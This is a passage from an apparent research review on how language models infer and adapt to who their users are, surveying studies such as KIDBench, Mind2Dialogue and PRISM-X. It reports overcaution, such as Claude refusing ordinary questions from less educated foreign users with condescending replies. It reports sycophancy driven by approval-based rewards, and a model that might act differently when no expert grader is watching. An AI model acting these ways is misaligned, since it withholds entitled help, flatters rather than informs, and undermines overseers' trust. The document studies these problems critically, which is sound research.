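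The model's answer then depends heavily on who the grader is. If users' clicks set the reward, following the grader means seeking users' approval. If a nurse who knows about the girl's eating disorder grades the answer, following the grader leads to the careful reply. But a model that optimises only for the grade might go back to giving the schedule once it predicts nobody like the nurse is checking.

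Many graders are now language models, and their instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with judges that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

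### Missing or misdirected

Sycophancy is weak evidence that language models lack the ability to model an audience. A model that mirrors a user's political views only when it has inferred them correctly must both infer those views and use them in its answer. Serving a grader whose wishes appear nowhere in the request also requires inferring those wishes and acting on them. These models have the ability, but training has taught them to use it for the wrong purpose. Agreeing with an opinion the user has stated requires only reading it, so much of what the standard test measures may be little evidence either way about how well models understand their users.

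Several mechanisms could produce similar replies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text could barely tell them apart, while the model's activations separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer on. But the three kinds were strongest on different inputs, so the separation may partly reflect differences in the prompts.

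A model that can track approval may not be able to serve a user's interests just as well if developers changed the reward, because approval is easier to read. A user who says what she thinks the answer is also reveals what she would like to hear, but the girl's interests depend on an illness she may be hiding and on what she does after the conversation ends. Training on approval gives a model little practice in working out a user's interests, so this part of audience modelling may still need separate training.

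The attempts to reduce sycophancy in *ELEPHANT* show how hard it is for models to tell when to validate a user. Models instructed to be less validating where appropriate tended to apply the instruction to nearly every request or to almost none. Training worked better. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of answers in which the better one validated the user only if people had done so too. On advice questions, its validation rate went from 59 points above people's to 12 points below. But an average close to people's doesn't show that the model now validates the same users that people would. Researchers would have to compare the two request by request to find out.

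## The costs of guessing who the user is

A chatbot that tries harder to work out who is typing will also act on more wrong guesses. A girl with an eating disorder may get a careful answer more often, but a man who likes sewing may get advice meant for a woman, and an adult who writes poor English may get answers meant for a child. Even a correct guess can do harm if the chatbot gives that person a worse answer or reveals something they wanted to keep private.

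### Guesses from stereotypes

*Reading Between the Prompts* describes 14,000 staged conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. A simulated user introduced themselves and then asked six times for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. The introduction either stated the user's age, gender, race or income level, or gave no such information. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread or watching films, and others used items typical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

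The researchers trained probes on the introductions alone, with "no information" as one of the labels. When the introduction gave no information and the topics were stereotypically Asian, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the share rose from 0% with neutral topics to 24.6% with stereotypically Asian ones.

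When the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a chatbot what it assumes about you may therefore not reveal an assumption that shapes its answers.

Some of these guesses were reasonable, because the researchers took some of the items from studies of each group's actual preferences. Conversations in which the user's stated identity contradicted the stereotype are a better test. For white and non-binary users, and for anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama's probe got the user's stated gender wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

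Suppose a man introduces himself as a man and then mentions six interests, each twice as common among women. If the interests are independent, they multiply the odds that the user is a woman by 64. But if only one woman in a thousand would introduce herself as a man, and men and women are equally common, the chance that this user is a woman is still about 6%. A model that switches to "woman" has given the interests far too much weight or is no longer taking the introduction into account.

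The probes' exact figures are doubtful because the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" in neutral conversations with no stated age, and Holmov and colleagues found that similar probes did badly on natural conversations. The change in the models' answers is firmer evidence. When a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 8% to 26% more of its answers to indirect questions.

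The researchers then tried to correct the models' assumptions by steering. Pushing a model towards the identity the user had stated worked well, although pushing too hard reduced its answers to the name of the group. When the user had stated no identity, pushing the model towards "no information" mostly failed, and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

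### Real conversations

Few people mention six stereotypes in a row. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 34,500 real conversations with people who had reported their age, gender and other details. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven attributes from a subset of these conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

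The researchers also added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of the conversations and had three open models answer them. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups was at most $571. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000, and the topic was the best predictor of the recommended salary. Talk of luxury travel raised it and talk of job hunting lowered it. The models were also more likely to recommend a doctor to users who had been talking about pets.

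These results weaken the case that models discriminate by working out which group a user belongs to, but they also show that advice can be unequal without such a guess. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Forbidding a model to infer age would not remove that effect. Telling the models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user helped only with political questions.

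When a model does guess who the user is, the guess can matter. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race from the same prompts in which the users sought advice. It recognised 99.3% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, 9.7% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. Without any cue, it usually answered "Unknown". But its salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,239 between users it inferred were Black and those it inferred were white. The inferred race made no significant difference to its medical or legal advice.

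### Worse answers for some users

The inequality objection goes back to Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. Some biographies described a user who was less educated, foreign, or a speaker of English as a second language.

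Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a user biography and 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian. When it described an Iranian with the same interests but little education, Claude answered 69.3% correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. Claude declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead.

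Claude answered the same questions correctly for other people, so it had the world knowledge, and the biography made its answers worse. GPT-4 rarely refused anyone, but it also did worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users.

The biographies were crude, however. In one, an astrophysicist writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?", which a model might read as a cue to role-play. Some of Claude's replies were in broken English and mentioned "my village", so it seems to have been imitating the user rather than talking down to them.

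Later studies suggest that biographies exaggerate the problem. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 24 combinations of a task and a user attribute (age, gender or race). When users stated the attribute themselves, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations, compared with 9 when the models had real conversation histories and 1 when the system prompt included a name. The researchers suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request for a personalised answer.

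In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a similar contrast in two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American Vernacular English and didn't mention race, they almost never refused, but their answers on subjects such as politics and religion were more negative in tone.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports no refusals for any of eight identity groups, but its requests were for career advice, which models have little reason to deny anyone. By contrast, the topics Claude had withheld information about in 2024 included anatomy, drugs and weapons.

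The disadvantage for people who write less fluent English has lasted longer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models writing requests in English of varying quality, translated from real Chinese requests. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on features such as content and spelling. A one-point improvement in a feature raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, while using a model ten times as large raised it by about 0.21. At 0.14 points per step, moving from the worst score to the best on one feature adds 0.42 points, twice the gain from the larger model.

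This doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged the writers. A request with poor "content" is vague, and a model may answer it badly because it can't tell what the person wants. If so, knowing more about the user might help the model work out what they probably meant, despite the wording.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The Personalization Trap* that a user profile can do harm. They gave 15 models the same emotional scenarios with different user profiles. The correct reading of each scenario did not depend on the user, yet several of the stronger models read the scenarios more accurately when the profile described someone socially advantaged.

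None of these later studies tested a leading 2026 model with the original biographies, so Claude's refusals in 2024 are weak evidence of how Claude behaves now. The newer results are still a reason to test any model that uses profiles, especially on questions where the right answer is the same for everyone.

### Privacy and the wrongly restricted adult

People choose whom to tell about an illness. A woman who asks a chatbot about dizziness and later about skipping meals hasn't told it that she has an eating disorder. If the system infers that she does, it produces sensitive information that she didn't choose to share and may not know exists. If it also stores the inference, someone who shares her account might see it, and a data breach could expose it to strangers. A false inference can do the same damage, and she may find it harder to dispute because she made no statement that she could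 correct.

An inference that is used for one reply and then discarded intrudes less on privacy than one stored in a permanent profile. But some of the most useful inferences need a record, because a single remark about lunch means little on its own. Users who know that a chatbot keeps such a record may also stop making these remarks. The people with the most to hide would probably stop first, and they include some of the people the system is meant to protect.

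When the system mistakes an adult for a child, she doesn't get the answer she asked for. If she is trying to conceive and asks when ovulation occurs, after a refusal she may turn to a worse source or miss that month's chance. She may also have to give up some privacy by sending a company an image of her face or passport to lift the restriction. And she loses the standing adults normally have to get accurate information and decide for themselves what to do with it.

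Wrong restrictions are unlikely to affect all groups equally. In the earlier example of age prediction, a system wrongly flagged 45 of 900 adults, or 5%. Suppose 100 of those adults write halting English, and the system treats simple sentences and spelling mistakes as signs of youth. It might flag 25 of them and only 20 of the other 800. The overall rate would still be 5%, but the rate would be 25% for adults with halting English and 2.5% for everyone else. A company that published only the overall rate would hide this difference.

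### Fitting the adjustment to the evidence

A model can avoid many of these harms by considering the request before guessing who the user is. In the fasting formula, a guess about the user matters only if different users need different answers. The science questions in the 2024 study each had one correct option, so the user's biography should not have changed the reply. The same is true of most requests to fix a spreadsheet or explain photosynthesis, apart from the level of the explanation. Anthropic's rule against unfounded guesses about age fits this approach, since a model can recognize that fasting is risky for some people without assuming that this user is one of them.

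When users need different answers, how much a model adjusts its reply should depend on how strong its evidence about the user is. Suppose someone asks how many energy drinks they can safely have while revising tonight, and there is a 10% chance that they are 13. The safe amount of caffeine is lower for a 13-year-old than for an adult. Here are invented values for three replies.

| Reply | Worth to an adult | Worth to a 13-year-old | Expected value at 10% |
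|---|---|---|---|
| The adult limit only | 10 | −20 | 7.0 |
| The adult limit, plus a sentence giving the lower limit for teenagers | 9.5 | 6 | 9.15 |
| No answer until the user proves their age | −10 | 8 | −8.2 |

The extra sentence lowers an adult's score by half a point and raises a 13-year-old's by 26, so it is worth adding once the chance that the user is 13 passes about 2%. Compared with adding the sentence, demanding proof of age raises the 13-year-old's score by only 2 more points and lowers the adult's by another 19.5, so it is the better choice only when that chance is above about 91%. Weak evidence that the user is 13 can therefore justify the sentence but falls far short of justifying a demand for proof.

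This assumes that the small adjustment protects the child. If most 13-year-olds would ignore the added sentence, so that the second reply was worth −18 to them, the restriction would become the best choice at about 43%. Some requests can't be made safe with a minor change. A chatbot can't make sexual roleplay suitable for a 13-year-old by adding a sentence, so it has to restrict on weaker evidence and accept that it will turn away some adults.

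People also seem to dislike heavy personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that used stored information about them with answers that didn't. They preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to personalise more aggressively, people preferred the answer without memory 49.3% of the time. These comparisons came from cases where memory had changed the answer a lot, so they don't show that people dislike small adjustments.

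A personalised answer can also leave out something useful without the user noticing. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models left out more of the useful suggestions when they were given a user profile or stored memories, and that the user's gender, age and physical health affected which ones they left out. Adding a warning in case the user is a teenager avoids this problem, because an adult still gets the full answer.

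When the stakes are high and no single reply suits everyone, the chatbot can ask about, for instance, a heart condition, and the user can decide what to disclose. But disclosure carries a risk too. Weeber and colleagues found that, of the cues they compared, a user's own statement of an attribute most often led to different answers for different groups, even when the attribute was irrelevant to the question. A user who mentions a heart condition when asking about energy drinks shouldn't get more timid salary advice an hour later.

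A dashboard like Chen and colleagues' could also let users see and correct what a system assumes about them. The steering results suggest that corrections can work when the user supplies the right answer. Getting the system to assume nothing is harder, because steering towards "no information" mostly failed. Asking a chatbot what it assumes isn't an adequate substitute for a dashboard, because the models rarely reported using a stereotype when asked.

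If adults can correct a system's mistake about their age, a 13-year-old can use the same control to claim to be thirty. Companies could let anyone change assumptions that affect only tone, interests or the level of an explanation, but ask for stronger evidence before lifting a safeguard. The man could then fix his sewing advice immediately, but the woman trying to conceive would still have to prove her age, unless the system had answered her question without restricting her.

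## Whether general ability or dedicated training improves audience modelling

Many of the problems with guessing about users come from wrong guesses, so they would shrink if models judged their users better. If modelling users is part of modelling the world, models should improve at it as they become more capable in general. If it is a separate capability, developers will have to train it deliberately.

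### What would make it a separate capability

The clearest evidence that knowing facts and judging users are separate abilities would be two models with opposite strengths, one that knows more facts but misjudges its users and one that knows fewer facts but judges its users well. Models that are good with facts and bad with users would not be enough on their own, because judging users may be a harder task that depends on the same ability.

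It would also help to know how well models' scores on neutral questions predict how they treat users. If the scores predict this poorly, general ability is not enough. A strong correlation would be harder to interpret, since a company with a large budget may train its models well in both general ability and audience modelling.

The most useful result for developers would be that training improves answers to particular users and leaves factual scores unchanged. Researchers would have to measure factual scores before and after training, and check the model's answers to other users in case it has only learned to give everyone the same careful answer.

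### The same question with and without a child

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, introduced KIDBench, which tests how models answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions, 50 in each of ten categories such as self-harm, bullying, online privacy and harmless curiosity, and asked the models each one in three versions. The no-cue version is a bare question, such as "How are babies made?" In the implicit-cue version, the user might ask how a baby gets inside a mommy's tummy and add that a girl at school knows but won't tell. The explicit-age version uses the bare question with a system prompt stating that the model is "responding to a child aged 7–11".

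Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on safety, fit with the child's stage of development, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. The table gives the average of the five scores. The last number in most of the model names is the size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The final column is the gain from hints divided by the gain from giving the age.

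| Model | No cue | Implicit cue | Explicit age | Share of the gain that hints recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.87 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.01 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2.74 | 3.52 | 4.40 | 47% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2.88 | 3.98 | 4.83 | 56% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 2.82 | 4.14 | 4.85 | 65% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 2.93 | 3.59 | 4.68 | 38% |
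| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.61 | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 3.14 | 4.29 | 4.98 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.31 | 4.43 | 4.87 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.92 | 4.27 | 4.87 | 69% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.06 | 3.99 | 4.87 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.03 | 4.00 | 4.76 | 56% |

On average, hints raised the score by 0.887 points, about 53% of the 1.667-point gain from stating the age explicitly.

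The questions in the first column contain nothing to suggest that the reader is a child, so the low scores there are not failures of inference. The judge marked every answer as if a child would read it, so a good answer for an adult could score badly. Without a cue, the models averaged 3.89 for safety but only 2.30 for developmental fit. When they were told the age, both averages were close to 4.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing for a younger reader rather than from removing dangerous content.

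Every model scored above 3.8 when the system prompt gave the age. That prompt contained no facts about babies or bullying, so the models must already have known a good deal about how to answer a child. This supports the view that models have the ability but don't use it. However, when the only cues were in the wording of the implicit-cue questions, which was meant to make it obvious that a child was asking, scores improved only a little over half as much. The models may never have learned to adjust their answers to such wording.

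The explicit-age condition can't settle this because it gives the model an instruction as well as the user's age. Developers train models to follow the system prompt, and "responding to a child" describes a task. Some of the 0.780-point difference between the hints and the explicit age may come from that instruction. Putting "I'm 9" in the user's message instead would show how much difference knowing the age makes without the instruction.

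The hints also add information beyond who seems to be speaking. For example, one question is whether it is safe to take medicine by yourself. The version with hints adds that the user has a headache, their mother is asleep, and there is red syrup in the cabinet. Those details would help a model give any user a more specific warning. Some versions with hints also include false claims, such as a video's advice to drink a whole cup of cough syrup. This may help explain why the judge found factual errors in 7.6% of answers with hints and 3.4% of answers without them.

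The judge is a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves. Arif and colleagues compared it with six other possible judges on 100 answers. The six agreed fairly well with it about which answers were better (correlations of 0.66 to 0.72) but scored them 0.08 to 0.47 points higher on average. No expert scored answers on the same scale. The judge also comes from the same company as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has the highest score in two of the three conditions.

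A model can know a user's age and still misunderstand their situation. Of 65 answers to questions where a parent or relative might be causing the harm, 24.6% referred the child to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an adult who wasn't involved. "Talk to your parents" is sensible advice for most nine-year-olds, but a model that gives it in these cases has missed what the child just said.

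### Whether stronger models do better

Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models recovered more of the gain from hints. That fits the view that general ability helps, although Gemma 4 is also a newer generation than Gemma 3.

Comparisons between model families are less clear. Qwen 3.5-4B is about a seventeenth the size of Llama 3.3-70B, but it recovered 57% of its gain from hints, compared with 43% for Llama. The larger model almost certainly knows more facts, so this is the closest KIDBench comes to a pair with opposite strengths. The evidence is still weak, because the two models' scores with hints differed by only 0.14 points, Qwen is newer, and KIDBench doesn't test general factual knowledge.

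The models that answered children best when they knew the child's age were mostly the ones that answered best with hints. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores in the table is about 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both sets used the same questions and judge, which probably strengthened the correlation.

A model needs some general ability to fit its answers to an audience, because it can't tailor an answer in a language it can barely write. Llama 3.2-3B's average on the no-cue questions fell from 2.79 in English to 1.27 in Urdu, and it did worse on all five measures. Gemma 4-31B scored 3.34 in Urdu, higher than in English.

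Stronger models had mixed results in other tests. GPT-5 judged uninformed people less fairly than two older reasoning models did. GPT-5.1 recognised the risks about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gave older people far fewer safe answers.

Nobody seems to have tested many models on both factual knowledge and audience modelling and correlated the scores. KIDBench's 13 models would be too few for a precise answer. A correlation of 0.8 among them would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.94, which covers both a loose connection and a very close one. The study would also need the most capable models, whereas the three closed models in KIDBench were their companies' smaller ones.

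The choice of test would matter too, because a model can seem attentive by copying the user's style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue conversations between people and compared their replies with what the people had written. The models often matched the other speaker more closely than the person had. In 79% of comparisons, for example, they reused significantly more of that speaker's words. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than models trained only to predict text. Larger models copied slightly less than smaller ones, but this difference was not statistically reliable. A test that rewarded similarity to the user could therefore favour the models that are worst at responding to hints about a child.

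### Training a model to answer children

Arif and colleagues also trained a model, KIDLlama, starting from Llama 3.1-8B. Six other models wrote answers to children's questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro criticised them over two rounds of revision. The researchers kept 22,097 examples whose answers got full marks on every measure, and trained KIDLlama to reproduce those answers. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek's judgements scored KIDLlama's answers and suggested improvements.

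KIDLlama scored 4.92 with no cue, 5.00 with hints and 4.95 when given the age. The model it started from scored 2.81, 3.11 and 4.01, though the questions may not have been exactly the same.

These are large gains, but the first score suggests that KIDLlama answers everyone as if they were a child. Its scores with no cue and with hints differ by 0.08 points, compared with 0.30 before training. It seems to have become better at answering children without becoming better at recognising them. That would be fine in an app used only by children, but in a general chatbot, the healthy man might get an explanation of fasting written for a nine-year-old. Testing the model on adults' questions would show whether this happens.

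Qwen 3.6-27B scored 4.98 with only the user's age in its system prompt, so training could add almost nothing on this scale for a strong model that knows the user's age. Llama 3.1-8B scored only 4.01 with the same instruction and had much more to gain. If a stronger model can do with one sentence what a weaker one needed thousands of training examples to do, the training may mostly have made up for a lack of general ability.

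Three human annotators compared KIDLlama with Qwen on 90 questions and preferred KIDLlama's answer 53 to 56 times and Qwen's 27 to 37 times. A child psychologist and another reviewer with psychology training also preferred KIDLlama in separate blinded comparisons, though they found its validation excessive. These human judgements matter because DeepSeek influenced both the training and the automatic scores, so part of the gain on those scores may come from KIDLlama learning to produce answers that DeepSeek rates highly. But the annotators were all adults, and if Qwen answered without the age instruction, their preference partly repeats the finding that models need to be told who they are talking to.

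The researchers don't appear to have tested KIDLlama's factual knowledge before and after training. They can't assume that its accuracy stayed the same, because simplifying an answer for a child can make it wrong. The gain is therefore not evidence of a separate capability in the sense set out above.

### Training on what the user leaves unsaid

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models about users more generally. They start from the premise that ordinary conversations don't record what the user was thinking, so models are rarely trained on answers written by someone who knew the user's thoughts.

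They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate both sides of each conversation. At every turn, it first updated a written description of the user's hidden state, including goals, mood and trust in the assistant, and then used that state to write the user's message. It then wrote the assistant's reply, also with access to the state, which is why the researchers call this assistant the Oracle. The student, the model being trained, had to learn to produce the Oracle's reply from a fixed description of the person and the conversation, without access to the changing state.

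The researchers trained three open models on 8,244 examples, a mix of complete conversations and questions about the simulated users. On PrefEval, which tests whether replies respect preferences a user expressed earlier, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.4% to 56.8%, Llama-3.1-8B from 24.5% to 65.4% and OLMo-3-7B from 52.5% to 79.1%. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training examples, scored only 21.1%. It could apparently write suitable replies when given the simulated user's hidden state, and the trained models learned to do some of this without it.

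The most useful evidence about what dedicated training teaches comes from an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of Llama only on conversations and another only on questions about users.

| Training | Replies that follow the user's preferences | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Conversations only | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Questions only | 22.7% | 38.6% |
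| Both | 65.4% | 37.5% |

Training a model to answer questions about users did not improve its replies to them, and training it to reply hardly improved its answers to the questions. Inferring things about a user and using them in a reply therefore seem to be separate skills that need separate training. However, the two kinds of training used different amounts of data, and the training questions had the same four-option format as the test, so some of the difference may come from practice with that format.

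General ability still mattered. Without this training, GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on the preference test and outperformed the trained Qwen model on every measure that Wang and colleagues reported for both.

The training also didn't help evenly. On BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, Llama's score rose from 18.5% to 43.3% on questions about what someone believes, while OLMo's fell from 30.2% to 22.0%. The researchers don't appear to have used a general factual test. They would need one before concluding that the training left everything else intact, because OLMo got worse at a closely related skill.

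There is a limit to what a student can learn from a teacher who knows more. In the researchers' analysis, a perfect student learns

q̄(y | x) = Σ q(s | x) × q(y | x, s)

where *x* is what the student can see, *y* is a reply, and the sum runs over the hidden states *s* that fit *x*. The student reproduces the Oracle's replies in proportion to how likely each state is. It therefore has the same weakness as a perfect predictor of text, which gives the careful answer about fasting only as often as the girl is likely to be the one asking. An Oracle that always knows who is asking never demonstrates what to do when one can't tell.

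### Keeping an explicit estimate of the user

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built a system called PUMA that deals with this uncertainty directly. It keeps an estimate of the user's hidden state, predicts how each possible action would change that state, and chooses the action *a* with the lowest value of

G(a) = expected uncertainty about the user after their next message + expected distance of that message from what the designers want to see

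The fasting formula has no term like the first one, because it values an answer only by its immediate effect on the user. Under PUMA's rule, asking the girl how she has been eating can be the best move even though the question tells her nothing, because her reply will make it clearer who she is.

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA as a counsellor for simulated clients who were not yet considering changing their behaviour. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 75.9% of clients reached the stage of preparing to change, compared with 52% for the best other method. These percentages fit a group of 29 clients, which would mean 22 reached that stage with PUMA and 15 with the other method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages were 83% and 59%.

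PUMA correctly identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time in real transcripts, compared with 66.7% for a model given only a long prompt. The difference is only about nine of 427 turns. The better counselling results therefore probably came more from how the system used its estimate than from greater accuracy.

PUMA adds prompts to an existing model without training it, so what the model knows can't have changed. This comes close to improving how the model treats users while leaving its world knowledge alone. But Luo and colleagues don't appear to have checked whether the replies stayed as accurate, and careful prompting would also be expected to improve the replies if the model already had the ability.

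The size of the benefit is uncertain. The simulated clients became readier to change when the counsellor's words resembled sentences in their profiles, so a system could succeed by mentioning the right topics. The model that rated the counselling gave PUMA 4.37 out of 5 and real counsellors 3.85, but this difference may reflect the judge's preferences more than the quality of the counselling.

### Training on real people's ratings

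Real users can also provide the training signal. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, one had the person's details or preferences in its prompt, one had extra training on everybody's ratings, and one had training that also accounted for each person's own ratings.

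On a 100-point scale, people rated the individually trained model 5.78 points higher than the ordinary one, and the model trained on everybody's ratings 4.33 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people like in general. Adding information about the person to the prompt lowered ratings by 3.61 points, largely because those answers were shorter.

The trained models were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and did more to form a relationship with the user. People rewarded both tendencies. Dedicated training can therefore make a model more popular while teaching it little about how its users differ, and some of what it learns may be against users' interests.

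### Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

KIDBench's longer conversations, Mind2Dialogue's training data and PUMA's counselling test all depend on models playing people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each of their participants and repeat the experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32.3% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Letting GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations raised this to only 40.1%. By comparison, the real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

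Simulated users may therefore be good enough for deciding which of two training methods most people would prefer. But the simulation mostly lost the differences between people, which audience modelling depends on.

Models imitating children can answer too accurately. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, on questions about short texts. The pupils in the main comparison group got 69% right. Six models instructed to answer as a typical fifth-grader got 96% to 99% right, even though the prompt warned that the pupil might make mistakes. If anything, more capable models were less realistic. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

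This result comes from reading tests rather than conversations, but it matters for training. A simulated nine-year-old who understands everything will never misread a warning or lose track of a long answer, so training a chatbot with her would not teach it to be clearer. Human annotators judged 70% of the simulated child's questions in KIDBench's conversations to be clearly childlike, but they were judging how the questions sounded, which is little evidence of what the child would have understood.

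Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators cooperated too readily and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, the systems being tested succeeded more often than they did with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), however, found that simulated users made systems look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones.

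If simulated users are too cooperative, training could teach a chatbot the wrong way to handle the fasting question. In the earlier example, the chatbot could give everyone the careful answer, or it could ask about trouble with eating and give the full facts to anyone who said no. Asking was better only if the girl was honest more than 40% of the time. Training with a simulated girl who is honest 90% of the time will favour asking, which is the worse choice if real girls are honest only 30% of the time.

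The evidence on simulated patients depends on who or what checks them. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine participants with knowledge or experience of treating addiction rated simulated patients as realistic, and one said it felt like talking to a real person. But *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than in therapy, the setting clinicians know. A simulated patient who sounds right to a clinician may therefore not sound like a chatbot user.

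Comparing simulated patients with real ones can reveal errors that an expert reader would miss. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated patients' answers to questionnaires, including one for depression and one for eating disorders, with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients' individual answers differed from the real ones in ways the totals did not show. For the girl, the pattern of answers matters more than the total, because a chatbot has to recognise her from one or two remarks.

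A clinically trained researcher reviewed the 30 simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which were based on 40 documented cases, yet the paper warns that they can't reproduce the full course of real distress. Simulators can improve when researchers have real behaviour to compare them with. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap with the pupils by limiting how much of each text the simulated child could remember. They could do this because they had more than 71,000 answers from real children, collected with parental consent. Comparable records of children in distress talking to chatbots would be much harder to collect and share, because the conversations are private and a researcher who sees a child in danger can't simply keep recording.

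## How to test knowledge, inference and use separately

A simulated girl, however realistic, is of little use in a test if the grader doesn't know the chatbot was answering her. Many safety tests show the grader only the question and the answer, so a fasting schedule gets the same score whether it goes to the healthy man or the girl with the eating disorder. If the grader assumes the user is an ordinary adult, a chatbot can score well while failing every user like the girl.

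### How much the score depends on the reader

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading such scores can be. They chose 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with the user's profile.

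Without a user profile, o3 rated the answers at about 5 (safe). When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated them at about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users of medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For users of low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose towards 6, so the presence of a profile did not by itself lower the rating.

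The models had received only the questions, so they could not adapt their answers. The two-point drop therefore shows how much the right answer depends on who is asking, but not that the models misjudged anyone.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge without the profile. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, though the two lists largely overlapped.

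The remaining gap could have several causes. The models still lacked most of the 14 facts in each profile, and they may have ignored some of the facts they did receive. o3 may also have rated the answers too harshly; Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against those of experts. To test this, professionals could write the best answer they can for each user, and o3 could rate those too. If their answers also scored only 4, o3's harsh ratings would account for much of the gap.

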